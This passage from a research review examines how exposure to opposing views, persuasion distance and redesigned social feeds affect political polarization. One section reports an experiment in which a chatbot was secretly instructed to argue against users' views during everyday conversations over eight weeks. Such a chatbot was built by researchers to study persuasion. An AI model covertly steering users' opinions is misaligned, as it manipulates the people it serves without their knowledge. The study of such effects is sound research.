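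This resembles Nguyen's epistemic bubble, in which people lack information more than they distrust it. The viewers had strong reasons to distrust CNN, but after watching it for a month they had learned new things and moderated their views on the topics it covered. Those effects had faded two months later. The month of CNN also didn't change their wider political attitudes or reduce their affective polarization, according to a summary in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025).

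Broockman and Kalla's findings are almost the opposite of Levy's, in which feelings softened a little but opinions did not change. Platforms that want people to dislike each other less, or to agree more, would therefore be wise to measure feelings and opinions separately.

The experiment also tested only one direction, since it didn't pay CNN viewers to watch Fox News. Being paid to watch television for a month, with quizzes, is also far more exposure than any recommender could give people who are free to scroll away.

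### Seven months in Türkiye

Bowles and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments in Türkiye, where the government has much more influence over the media. In 2021 and 2022 they assigned opponents of the ruling party, the AKP, to follow pro-government outlets, and its supporters to follow anti-government ones. Participants followed their outlet on social media, received its top headlines weekly through an app and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories.

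After seven months, both groups had moved towards the other side. Following anti-government outlets reduced participants' intention to vote for the AKP by 6 percentage points, and following pro-government outlets raised it by 5. Government opponents who followed pro-government media also became 6 points less likely to intend to vote for opposition parties, and their warmer attitudes to the AKP lasted more than a year after the incentives ended. But government supporters who followed anti-government media became less certain about their vote without becoming more likely to choose the opposition, and their attitudes towards the AKP had returned to normal a year later.

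The results depended heavily on when people were surveyed. After four months, people who followed pro-government outlets had become somewhat more negative about the AKP, which looked like backfire, but by the end this had reversed. Hostility between the two sides had dropped at four months, but that drop had disappeared by seven. Most of the American experiments stopped after one or two months, so they could have measured similarly temporary effects. This is a reason not to treat a one-month result as permanent, though it doesn't show that Bail's Republicans would have changed direction.

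Moving towards an opposing view isn't always an improvement. Among participants with weaker party loyalties, following pro-government media reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 SD. In a country where this happens, a rule that gave everyone news from the other side would help the government persuade its critics. Advocates who judge counterpoints only by whether people become more moderate would count that as a success.

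### Broader search results

People can also meet opposing views through search engines, where they choose the question themselves. Someone who searches for "why coffee is bad for you" will mostly find reasons to worry about coffee. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this kind of searching, with 9,906 participants. People often phrased their searches in line with what they already believed, and the narrow results gave them little reason to change their minds.

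Asking people to correct for this themselves had little effect. In the last two studies, Leung and Urminsky instead used their own search engine and AI chatbot, which returned broader results even when the question was narrow. People who used them were more likely to revise their beliefs. According to Scientific American, participants rated the broader results just as useful and relevant as standard ones.

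That last finding is encouraging for counterpoints, given that readers of the Dutch news app Blendle clicked less often on diversified lists than on relevant ones. But most people scrolling through a feed, unlike people who search, don't have a question in mind. Biz New Orleans reports that the team is moving on to more politically charged subjects, where people may have stronger reasons to resist. Leung also told the outlet that the researchers need to find out when broader results might "inadvertently increase exposure to inaccurate content", which is also the worry about unfiltered counterpoints in recommender systems.

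### One conversation and eight weeks of hints

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the amount of exposure matters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared sparse, hidden persuasion with concentrated, open persuasion in the same group of people. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for everyday tasks for four weeks.

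For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

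| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The 1-point estimate could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a shift of about 2 points in the wrong direction to one of about 4 points in the right direction. The 0.034 SD estimate only just meets the statistical standard that Velez and colleagues had set. Neither treatment backfired on average. The open conversation moved people towards the argument they heard, by 0.42 SD among those who had supported basic income and by 0.22 SD among those who had opposed it.

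The hidden arguments had little effect partly because many people never saw them. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of participants in the hidden group still had no conversation that mentioned basic income. Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, though. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received the arguments because of the secret instructions was still only 0.068 SD. Participants whose habits created the most openings for the chatbot had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits created the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

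The number of words doesn't fully explain it either. Participants in the hidden group averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income, depending on which side the chatbot argued. At 54 words each, they read roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks. That is half to three quarters of what people read in the open conversation, but the effect was only a tenth as large. A sustained exchange, in which the chatbot can answer a person's objections, probably has a much larger effect than the same number of words scattered through conversations about something else.

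Timing exaggerates the contrast, because researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, while the hidden arguments had sometimes come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument in the day before that survey, the effect was about 0.10 SD. That comparison isn't randomized, but it fits Coppock's finding that persuasion fades quickly.

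*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the same gap more broadly. In one set of nearly 20,000 conversations, AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in ordinary life.

### What this means for a post in a feed

A counterpoint in a feed is more like one of the hidden arguments than like the open conversation. It is short, and people come across it while doing something else and get no answer to their objections. If the comparison holds, an occasional opposing post should change opinions very little in either direction, as Levy found on Facebook. It would then be unrealistic to expect counterpoints to end polarization, or to expect a few of them to make it much worse.

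But Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot, and posts in a feed might work differently. A chatbot has no party, while a post usually has an author whom the reader may already dislike. Few Americans have firm opinions on basic income, so a post about abortion or Trump might persuade people less. On the other hand, a platform could show someone several opposing posts a day, while the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden group's conversations. But Bail's bot delivered 24 tweets a day and had the opposite effect on Republicans, so showing people more posts won't necessarily persuade them more.

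Participants in the experiment who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD. These effects are all three to four times as large as the change in their opinions, so a platform that secretly added counterpoints to people's feeds might lose more goodwill than it gained in persuasion.

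## Does moderate counter-content work better than extreme?

An occasional opposing post probably changes opinions very little, but a company that shows counterpoints still has to choose between milder and stronger ones. In the earlier six-item example, a quota gave a user at −0.4 the opposing item at +0.2, while a weighted score added the one at +0.9 first. Which item would move the user more depends on how people react to a message's distance from their own position, and psychologists have disagreed about that for more than sixty years.

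### Three accounts of distance

In social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, each person has a latitude of acceptance, a range of positions around their own that they find tolerable, and a latitude of rejection, the positions they object to. They have no firm reaction to the positions in between. Messages within the latitude of acceptance persuade people, but those in the latitude of rejection fail or even push them away. Someone who wants a carbon tax of $50 a ton might listen to a case for $30 but dismiss a case for abolishing the tax. People who care deeply about an issue tend to reject a wider range of positions, so distant messages should work worst on committed partisans.

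Researchers who simulate opinions often simplify this theory to a cut-off, where people move partway towards views within a certain distance and ignore the rest. Under linear influence, there is no cut-off and people always move the same fraction of the distance, so a message twice as far away moves them twice as far. Under repulsion, people move towards nearby views and away from distant ones.

The table shows each account applied to the user at −0.4. People move by a tenth of the distance, and the cut-off, or the point where repulsion starts, is at a distance of 1.0.

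| Account | Counterpoint at +0.2 (distance 0.6) | Counterpoint at +0.9 (distance 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear influence | +0.06, to −0.34 | +0.13, to −0.27 |
| Cut-off | +0.06, to −0.34 | 0, stays at −0.40 |
| Repulsion | +0.06, to −0.34 | −0.13, to −0.53 |

The moderate item moves the user by the same amount under all three accounts, but the extreme item could move them about twice as far, not at all, or in the wrong direction. A company that doesn't know which account is right can compare the two items' expected shifts. The extreme item's expected shift is 0.13 times the difference between the probability of linear influence and the probability of repulsion. This exceeds the moderate item's 0.06 only if linear influence is at least 47 percentage points more likely than repulsion. With a 50% chance of linear influence, 40% of a cut-off and 10% of repulsion, the extreme item's expected shift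 would be 0.052, slightly less than the moderate item's.

### Sleep and poetry

In 1966 the psychologists Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko had students read an essay on how much sleep people need. Different versions recommended eight hours a night, seven, and so on down to none. They told some students that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was a YMCA director. Students who thought the YMCA director wrote the essay were most persuaded when it recommended three hours, and less persuaded when it recommended fewer. For those who thought the Nobel laureate wrote it, persuasion kept increasing down to one hour.

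An earlier experiment had a similar result. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, asked students to judge obscure poetry and then showed them an opinion that differed from theirs to varying degrees. Students who were told the opinion came from T. S. Eliot changed their own more when the difference was larger. Those who were told it came from an unknown student changed theirs most when the difference was moderate.

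Both experiments suggest that a view can be far from a person's own and still persuade them, up to a limit, and that the limit is higher when they respect the author. If trust in an author raised the user's cut-off from 1.0 to 1.4, the item at +0.9 would go from having no effect to having the larger one. But few people have strong opinions about sleep or obscure poems, and those opinions aren't tied to political parties. According to social judgment theory, people should reject views on immigration or abortion at a much smaller distance from their own.

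### A stranger's opinion

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested the accounts against each other. In the paper's first experiment, 89 sociology students in the Netherlands rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one stranger's rating of an issue and rated it again, repeating this with different strangers and issues. The students' shifts grew nearly linearly with their distance from the stranger's rating. By the paper's estimates, a student would shift about 5 points towards a stranger 30 points away and 14 points towards one 65 points away. These two distances are the same proportions of the scale as those in the worked case.

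The second experiment tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they dislike. A hundred students from across the university interacted in pairs through a computer. In some rounds, the software told them that their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a game or had sent them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7% of these rounds, compared with 7.4% of ordinary rounds. They moved towards it about a third of the time in both kinds of round.

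Takács and colleagues also checked for a cut-off beyond which people ignore other views. Participants kept their original rating in about 75% of cases when the stranger's view was among the closest quarter to their own, and in about half of cases otherwise. If people ignored distant views, they should have kept their rating most often when the stranger's view was far from their own.

These results favor linear influence, but they are weaker than they look because most students didn't dislike their partner. In the rounds meant to cause dislike, students rated their partners 57 out of 100 on average, compared with 60 in the other rounds, where 50 was neutral. They could also assume that their partner was a fellow student, and they saw a number without a party label or an angry caption.

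Random error could also produce some of the slope. Suppose a student whose usual view is 60 enters 70 the first time, and then sees a stranger's rating of 20. If the student returns to 60 on the second rating, this looks like a 10-point shift towards the stranger. Neither experiment had a group that rated each issue twice without seeing anyone's opinion, which would have shown how often this happens. In the second experiment, students left 58% of their ratings unchanged after seeing their partner's opinion, which suggests that such errors were fairly small there.

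### Arguments on Facebook

Two of the same researchers later worked on *Polarization on Social Media* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2024), a study of 199 Dutch Facebook users interested in politics. Participants read screenshots of Facebook posts that argued for or against tax deals for multinational companies or spending on development aid. They gave their own position on each topic before and after reading, and said what position they thought the post took.

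The researchers fitted a smooth version of the three accounts:

$$\text{shift} = \alpha d - \beta d^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance as a share of the scale, $\alpha$ is the persuasiveness of the argument and $\beta$ is how quickly that persuasiveness weakens with distance. If $\beta$ is 0, influence is linear. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, people move away from messages beyond a distance of $\alpha/\beta$. The estimates were about 0.21 for $\alpha$ and 0.26 for $\beta$, so this would begin at a distance of about 80% of the scale.

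On the −1 to +1 scale, that is a distance of 1.6. A user at −0.4 is at most 1.4 from any item, so no counterpoint would repel this user. With these estimates, the item at +0.2 would move the user by about 0.08 and the item at +0.9 by about 0.05. The moderate item would work better, but the extreme one would still move the user toward the opposing view.

However, both estimates are very uncertain, and adding distance to the model didn't improve its predictions of how people responded. Keijzer and colleagues describe their evidence for repulsion as weak. Among participants who answered again a week later, the shifts hadn't faded and may have grown, which is unusual for persuasion.

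The wording of the posts had a clearer effect than distance. Some posts used words about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, while others made the same case with words about loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal more to the right. According to the fitted model, the most right-wing readers would move away from any post worded in terms of harm and fairness, even one they nearly agreed with, but would move towards a post that appealed to loyalty and authority at any distance. This difference was no longer clear after a week, but it suggests that a company could pick a moderate counterpoint that fails because of its wording.

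In a second experiment, 272 people read short posts that earlier participants had written. Their opinions changed no more than those of a control group that read nothing. This shows why it matters that the earlier Dutch experiments had no control group. It also suggests that posts in real feeds may have little effect on opinions, since most are closer to these amateur posts than to a researcher's carefully written argument.

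### When a small amount of repulsion matters

Even weak repulsion could matter if millions of people saw distant views every day. Keijzer and colleagues put their estimates into a simulation of 50 users who influenced one another. The more widely users could interact, the less polarized they became, because the many small shifts towards other people's views outweighed the few cases of repulsion.

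*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) compares three simulated feeds: one that ignores users' opinions, one that favors similar views and one that favors controversy. When users could only move towards others' views or ignore them, the feed that ignored opinions brought users together, while the one that favored similar views kept them in separate groups. When users could also move away from others' views, the feed that ignored opinions pushed everyone to the ends of the opinion scale, and users drifted apart most slowly with the feed that favored similar views.

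The two simulations give different results partly because repulsion starts at different distances. Araújo assumed that it starts at a distance of 0.9 on the −1 to +1 scale, while Keijzer and colleagues estimated 1.6. With Araújo's numbers, a user at −0.4 would ignore the item at +0.2, and the one at +0.9 would push them away. Araújo acknowledges that the evidence for repulsion is mixed and presents the model as a study of what would happen if repulsion exists. The model isn't evidence that counterpoints polarize people, because its result depends on an assumption that most experiments don't support.

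### Moderate and extreme readers

The distance between a reader and a counterpoint depends on the reader's position as well as the item's. A user at −0.9 is 1.1 away from the moderate item at +0.2, which is beyond the cut-off in the worked case. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied the role of the reader's position in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, using working news recommenders with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States.

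The researchers collected thousands of real articles about immigration from a wide range of outlets, including far-left and far-right ones, and removed the names of the outlets and authors. In a preliminary survey, people rated a selection of the articles. Participants in the main experiment then saw six headlines with the opening words of each article, chose one to read, and repeated this over several rounds. The software chose the headlines in one of three ways:

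- The similar recommender favored articles liked by people with the participant's own political leaning.
- The balanced recommender took half of these suggestions from articles liked by people with other leanings.
- The control group saw articles picked at random.

In both recommenders, the software also favored articles that resembled the ones the participant had already chosen.

Afterwards, participants rated political parties on a feeling thermometer. The table shows the balanced recommender's effect on affective polarization compared with random articles, in thermometer points. These estimates come from the paper's regression. A reader's extremity runs from 1 (political center) to 6 (far left or far right).

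| Reader's extremity | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.5 | −2.8 |
| 2 | −3.9 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 6 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

In Germany, the balanced recommender lowered hostility among moderates and raised it among the politically extreme. For a reader in the center, hostility fell by about 0.25 SD, which is large for a few articles. The American estimates follow the same pattern, but they could easily be due to chance. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that hostility between American parties may be too entrenched for a short experiment to change. The American sample was also smaller, and its thermometer gaps varied much more, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the German one.

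The rise among extreme Germans is less certain than the drop among moderates. The regression shows that the effect differed with extremity, but it doesn't separately test whether the increase at the extreme end was greater than zero. It also models the effect as changing linearly with extremity, and most participants were near the center, so they largely determined the slope. The paper calls extreme users "largely immune" to recommenders in one passage but says in another that the balanced recommender polarized them.

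It's also unclear whether opposing views caused the drop in hostility, because people didn't necessarily read the articles from the other side. The balanced recommender gave left-wing Germans more articles that their own group had liked than the control group got. They read an average of 2.82 such articles out of five, compared with 1.22 in the control group, which got random articles, and 2.84 with the similar recommender. Moderates may have become less hostile because they read articles that people had enjoyed, whichever side those people were on.

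The balanced recommender didn't measurably change how extreme people's opinions on immigration were. The similar recommender made moderates in both countries more extreme, by about 0.19 SD for a reader in the center. Neither result shows people moving away from opposing arguments. If the German rise in hostility is real, it suggests that balanced news can make extreme readers dislike other parties more without changing their positions. The experiment can't show whether milder articles would have avoided this, because Ludwig and colleagues varied whose favorites people saw, not how extreme the articles were.

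### The message and the messenger

An item at +0.9 usually comes from a firmly conservative author. A liberal might reject it because the position is too distant or because they distrust the author. A recommender could choose a milder item in the first case and a different author in the second.

*Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2014) argues that the same message can reasonably push people in opposite directions depending on what they think of its author, as the newspaper report about the politician did in the earlier example. Glaeser and Sunstein call this asymmetric Bayesianism, and add that people who disagree with a message may even see it as a sign that the other side is desperate. A message can also evoke different memories in different people, so a report on police reform might remind one reader of a brutal arrest and another of a riot.

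They propose using what Sunstein calls surprising validators, people whom an audience trusts and would have expected to take the opposite position. Benton's *Breaking Up the Echo* argues more plainly that people tend to dismiss information that threatens their convictions but may reconsider if they can't easily dismiss the source. The earlier example of a conservative who supports a carbon tax fits this description.

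Surprise matters because an audience learns nothing from an endorsement that someone would have given anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose a conservative thinks there is a 20% chance that a carbon tax would do more good than harm. An environmental campaigner would praise the tax 95% of the time if it were good and 90% of the time if it weren't, so the praise should raise the conservative's estimate only to 21%. A conservative economist would praise it 30% of the time if it were good and 3% of the time if it weren't, so the same praise from the economist should raise the estimate to 71%. The same article could therefore succeed or fail depending on who wrote it.

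A validator could therefore make an extreme counterpoint persuasive, as the Nobel laureate did when arguing for one hour of sleep. But validators are scarce, since most people hold the views that others expect of them. They may also lose their influence if a recommender uses them too often. For example, conservatives who repeatedly see the same conservative defending carbon taxes may start to see that person as a campaigner.

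### Similar people who disagree

In *Reducing opinion polarization*, Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021) tested the related idea that people may listen to an opponent who resembles them in nonpolitical ways. They collected 158 short essays by ordinary Americans on whether the government should redistribute wealth. Another 1,068 people each read one essay, after seeing a profile listing what they had in common with its author, such as a hometown or a favorite band. The researchers randomly varied how similar the author was to the reader and whether reader and author agreed about redistribution.

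The opinion scale ran from −27 (strongly against redistribution) to +27 (strongly in favor). The essays covered nearly the whole range. One at −21 called taxation theft, and one at +27 compared the richest 1% to a tumor. Even so, people with strong views on either side became more moderate on average after reading an opposing essay. Those who read an essay they agreed with became more extreme.

The gap between reader and author shrank most when they started 15 to 20 points apart, or about 0.56 to 0.74 on the −1 to +1 scale. The worked case's moderate item falls inside this range, and its extreme item is far outside it. This is some of the best evidence for choosing moderate counterpoints, but the researchers didn't randomly assign exact distances. Most pairs only a few points apart already agreed, while pairs 40 points apart had to include at least one person with strong views, so differences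 between the people in each range may partly explain why the middle range did best.

People who felt close to an essay's author were also 86% more likely to move towards the author's opinion. But the researchers randomized similarity, not closeness, and people who feel close to strangers may simply be easier to persuade. The shifts linked to closeness were also smaller when the reader and author disagreed, as they would with counter-content, than when they agreed. Reading an opposing essay made people feel much less close to its author, while reading one they agreed with made them feel only slightly closer.

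A platform could copy part of this design by showing users what they have in common with the person who wrote a counterpoint. The profiles in the experiment were truthful, but they came from surveys of at least 75 questions, and many people would find it unsettling if a platform showed a stranger that much about them.

### Few direct tests

Very few experiments randomly assign some people to a moderate political counterpoint and others to an extreme one on the same question. Bochner and Insko made a similar comparison, but about sleep. The American experiment with extreme news sites described earlier (Casas and colleagues, *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*) found little backfire but had no group that read moderate sites. Bail's bots retweeted messages from across each side's range, so that experiment can't show how people would have reacted to the milder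 messages alone.

A good test would also vary the author. For example, a liberal who supports a carbon tax might read an argument for exempting rural drivers or for abolishing the tax, from either a conservative senator or a fellow liberal. Researchers would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 SD difference between the effects of moderate and extreme posts.

It should also measure what people conclude about the other side. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* describes research showing that people overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that accurate information generally makes them less hostile. A moderate counterpoint might correct that impression, while an extreme one might confirm it even if its argument persuaded someone. This may be a better reason to prefer moderate items than their persuasiveness, since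 the experiments on distance have mixed results on which kind persuades more.

In *Are we human, or are we users?*, Reuver, Mattis and colleagues (2021) propose that news recommenders estimate each user's "latitude of diversity", meaning how much difference that person accepts, and recommend items within it instead of using one level of distance for everybody. An open-minded moderate would get a wide range, while an extremist would get articles slightly less extreme than their usual reading. The proposal has no experiment behind it, and estimating the latitude would require a lot of personal data. The approach would also give the narrowest range of views to the people critics of feeds most want to reach.

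If there is a cut-off, a recommender could start with posts close to a user's position and move on to more distant ones. In the worked case, seven posts at +0.2 would move the user from −0.40 to about −0.09, just close enough for the item at +0.9 to have an effect. But this assumes each small shift lasts until the next post. Persuasion usually fades too quickly for that, so a user who saw one such post a month might never reach −0.09.

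## Field tests of feeds rebuilt to reduce hostility or add other views

Most of the experiments described so far gave people particular articles, posts or videos. A platform would instead reorder everything its users see every day, and users could still scroll past what they dislike. Several teams have tested changes like this, three of them around the 2024 US election. Some showed users less content from their own side, some reduced hostile posts from any side, and one compared five new feeds.

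### Less from people's own side

The main test of this on a real platform is still the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues described earlier. Seeing less like-minded content didn't measurably change people's political attitudes. The experiment wasn't precise enough to detect effects of 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, so it doesn't contradict later experiments that found effects of that size.

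Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, compared one-sided and balanced recommendations. They built a video site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and ran three studies on it with a total of 7,851 people. Each person started with a video the researchers had chosen, picked the next one from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos. One group's recommendations mostly took the same side as the video the person had just watched, while the other group's were split evenly between the two sides.

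The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had very little effect on their opinions. This counts against the views that one-sided recommendations radicalize people quickly and that balanced ones provoke a backlash. But each person had only one viewing session, and Liu and colleagues note that they can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on especially susceptible people.

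### Fewer hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostile posts regardless of which side they came from. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic rules, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. About a third of political posts met that threshold, or roughly a tenth of everything in the feed.

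After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved the hostile posts far down the feed, and in another it added more of them. The table compares the people with altered feeds in each experiment with that experiment's control group.

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | Anger while scrolling (0–100) |
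|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 | −5.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 | +5.1 |

The estimated effects on warmth are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the feed with fewer hostile posts. The differences in anger had disappeared by the final survey. There was no measurable drop in time spent on X or in likes and reposts, though the experiment was too small to detect modest changes. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any difference, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

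This is good evidence for a civility filter, but almost no evidence about the effects of showing people opposing views. The software treated vicious posts about Republicans and Democrats alike, and a feed full of polite posts from the user's own side would have passed the filter. Piccardi and colleagues also describe the hostile posts they added as aligned with participants' attitudes. If so, posts from a person's own side can make them colder towards the other party, even if they see no extra posts from opponents.

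### Quieter accounts on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders supply their own feeds. Brady and colleagues, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to build three feeds and randomly assigned them to 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third started from the engagement ranking, then moved down political posts that were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and moved up constructive political posts.

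The researchers' original plan also reserved at least a quarter of this third feed for posts from the other party. They dropped that rule after a referee questioned it, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see more counterpoints. The table compares the third feed with the engagement feed.

| Outcome | Third feed compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Toxic, moralized and political posts | Fewer |
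| Posts about political or social groups | More before the election, no difference after |
| Posts expressing positive emotion | Fewer before the election, more after |
| Constructive posts | Slightly fewer |
| Accuracy about how common divisive posts are | No clear difference |
| Accuracy about how acceptable others find toxic posts | Better |
| Enjoyment of Bluesky | Higher after the election |
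| Liking, sharing or posting divisive content | No clear difference |
| Weekly logins | No clear difference |

The drop in toxic posts is partly a result of the published design, which lowers the rank of those posts, although Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that the algorithm "did not moderate for controversial content". The drop in constructive posts is more surprising, since the feed was supposed to promote them. Brady and colleagues found that about a tenth of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed favored. Very frequent posters also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people, so moving their posts down removed some of both.

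The result on enjoyment is the most encouraging, because companies often fear that a calmer feed will bore people. The finding that behavior didn't change is much less informative, because for most kinds of divisive content the data could rule out only very large changes, such as engagement falling by more than 50–70% or rising by more than 100–175%.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, users of the engagement feed came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party than users of the newest-first feed did, particularly after the election. They also misjudged what others thought of toxic posts, but the two university accounts disagree on how. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight says users thought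 others were less tolerant than they were. Kellogg Insight's version is more plausible, because both accounts call the result unexpected and Brady explains it by saying that people see toxic posts start fights and conclude that others disapprove.

Some of these differences may be less certain than they look. The researchers filled in missing survey answers with the average for each person's feed group, which makes people in the same group look more alike than they were. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to a platform with more conservatives.

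### Five feeds on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the broadest of these tests. They held a contest in which researchers proposed new feeds, and a panel of experts helped pick three. The team added two more, using software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools for judging online comments. They then tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 Americans who had installed a browser extension. Of these, 2,729 were in a control group that kept the platforms' usual rankings. The five feeds worked as follows:

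- The constructive feed moved up posts and comments that scored highly for reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, common ground and personal stories.
- The constructive, less toxic feed did the same and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar content.
- The stereotype-challenging feed replaced the most political fifth of a user's posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
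- The cross-party feed replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would find interesting and valuable.
- The added-news feed inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating services considered reliable. It drew a quarter of them from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, up to a limit of 15% of the user's feed.

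The researchers surveyed people before the changes began, in the week before the election and again in January. They measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.05 SD.

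On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues note that this is similar to the 2.1 degrees in the experiment on hostile posts, but the comparison is loose because that experiment, by Piccardi and colleagues, measured only warmth towards the other party. In the five-feed experiment, about half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. This narrows the gap as much as liking opponents more would, but it isn't what most advocates of these feeds want.

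The table gives the results for each feed, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5% level. For scale, participants spent roughly 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only use on a computer.

| Feed | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
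| Constructive, less toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Stereotype-challenging | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Cross-party | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The difference between the best and worst feeds could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that added news works and cross-party approval doesn't. With the number of people on each feed, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or larger, nearly twice the overall average. The two significant results are also less certain than they appear, because testing five feeds makes a false positive more likely. Both are borderline under a standard correction for this.

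The overall result is more reliable because the researchers had planned in advance to combine the feeds. The index fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026 SD) and everyone else (0.032 SD), most of whom were Republicans or leaned Republican. This is somewhat reassuring, because Republicans in the experiment by Bail and colleagues moved away from the views in the liberal tweets they saw, though that experiment measured opinions rather than feelings.

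The feeds had no clear overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about how much the other party supports violence, or knowledge of the news, but general trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The lack of an effect on knowledge is odd for the added-news feed, whose designers wanted to inform people. If the news made users less hostile, it apparently didn't do so by teaching them more about current events, at least as measured by a quiz on a few headlines.

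### What the new feeds cost

The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, had a meaningful connection with someone, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Answers were worse by 0.068 SD for the added-news feed and by 0.064 SD for the stereotype-challenging feed. Either drop would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. These drops are small, but larger than the same feeds' effects on polarization.

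Stray and colleagues don't know why these two feeds did worse. They suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have replaced ones from accounts users followed. The last explanation fits the stereotype-challenging feed better, because the added-news feed didn't remove anything. The constructive, less toxic feed reduced polarization about as much as added news did, without clearly worsening people's experience. A company that mainly wanted less hostility would probably choose it.

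Most of the feeds reduced time spent on Facebook and raised it on X. The researchers suggest that Facebook, unlike X, had already tuned its ranking to hold people's attention. The cross-party feed, however, cut use of X by about half a minute a day, or a sixth. It was also the only feed that clearly reduced total time across the three platforms, by 0.30 minutes out of about 8.5.

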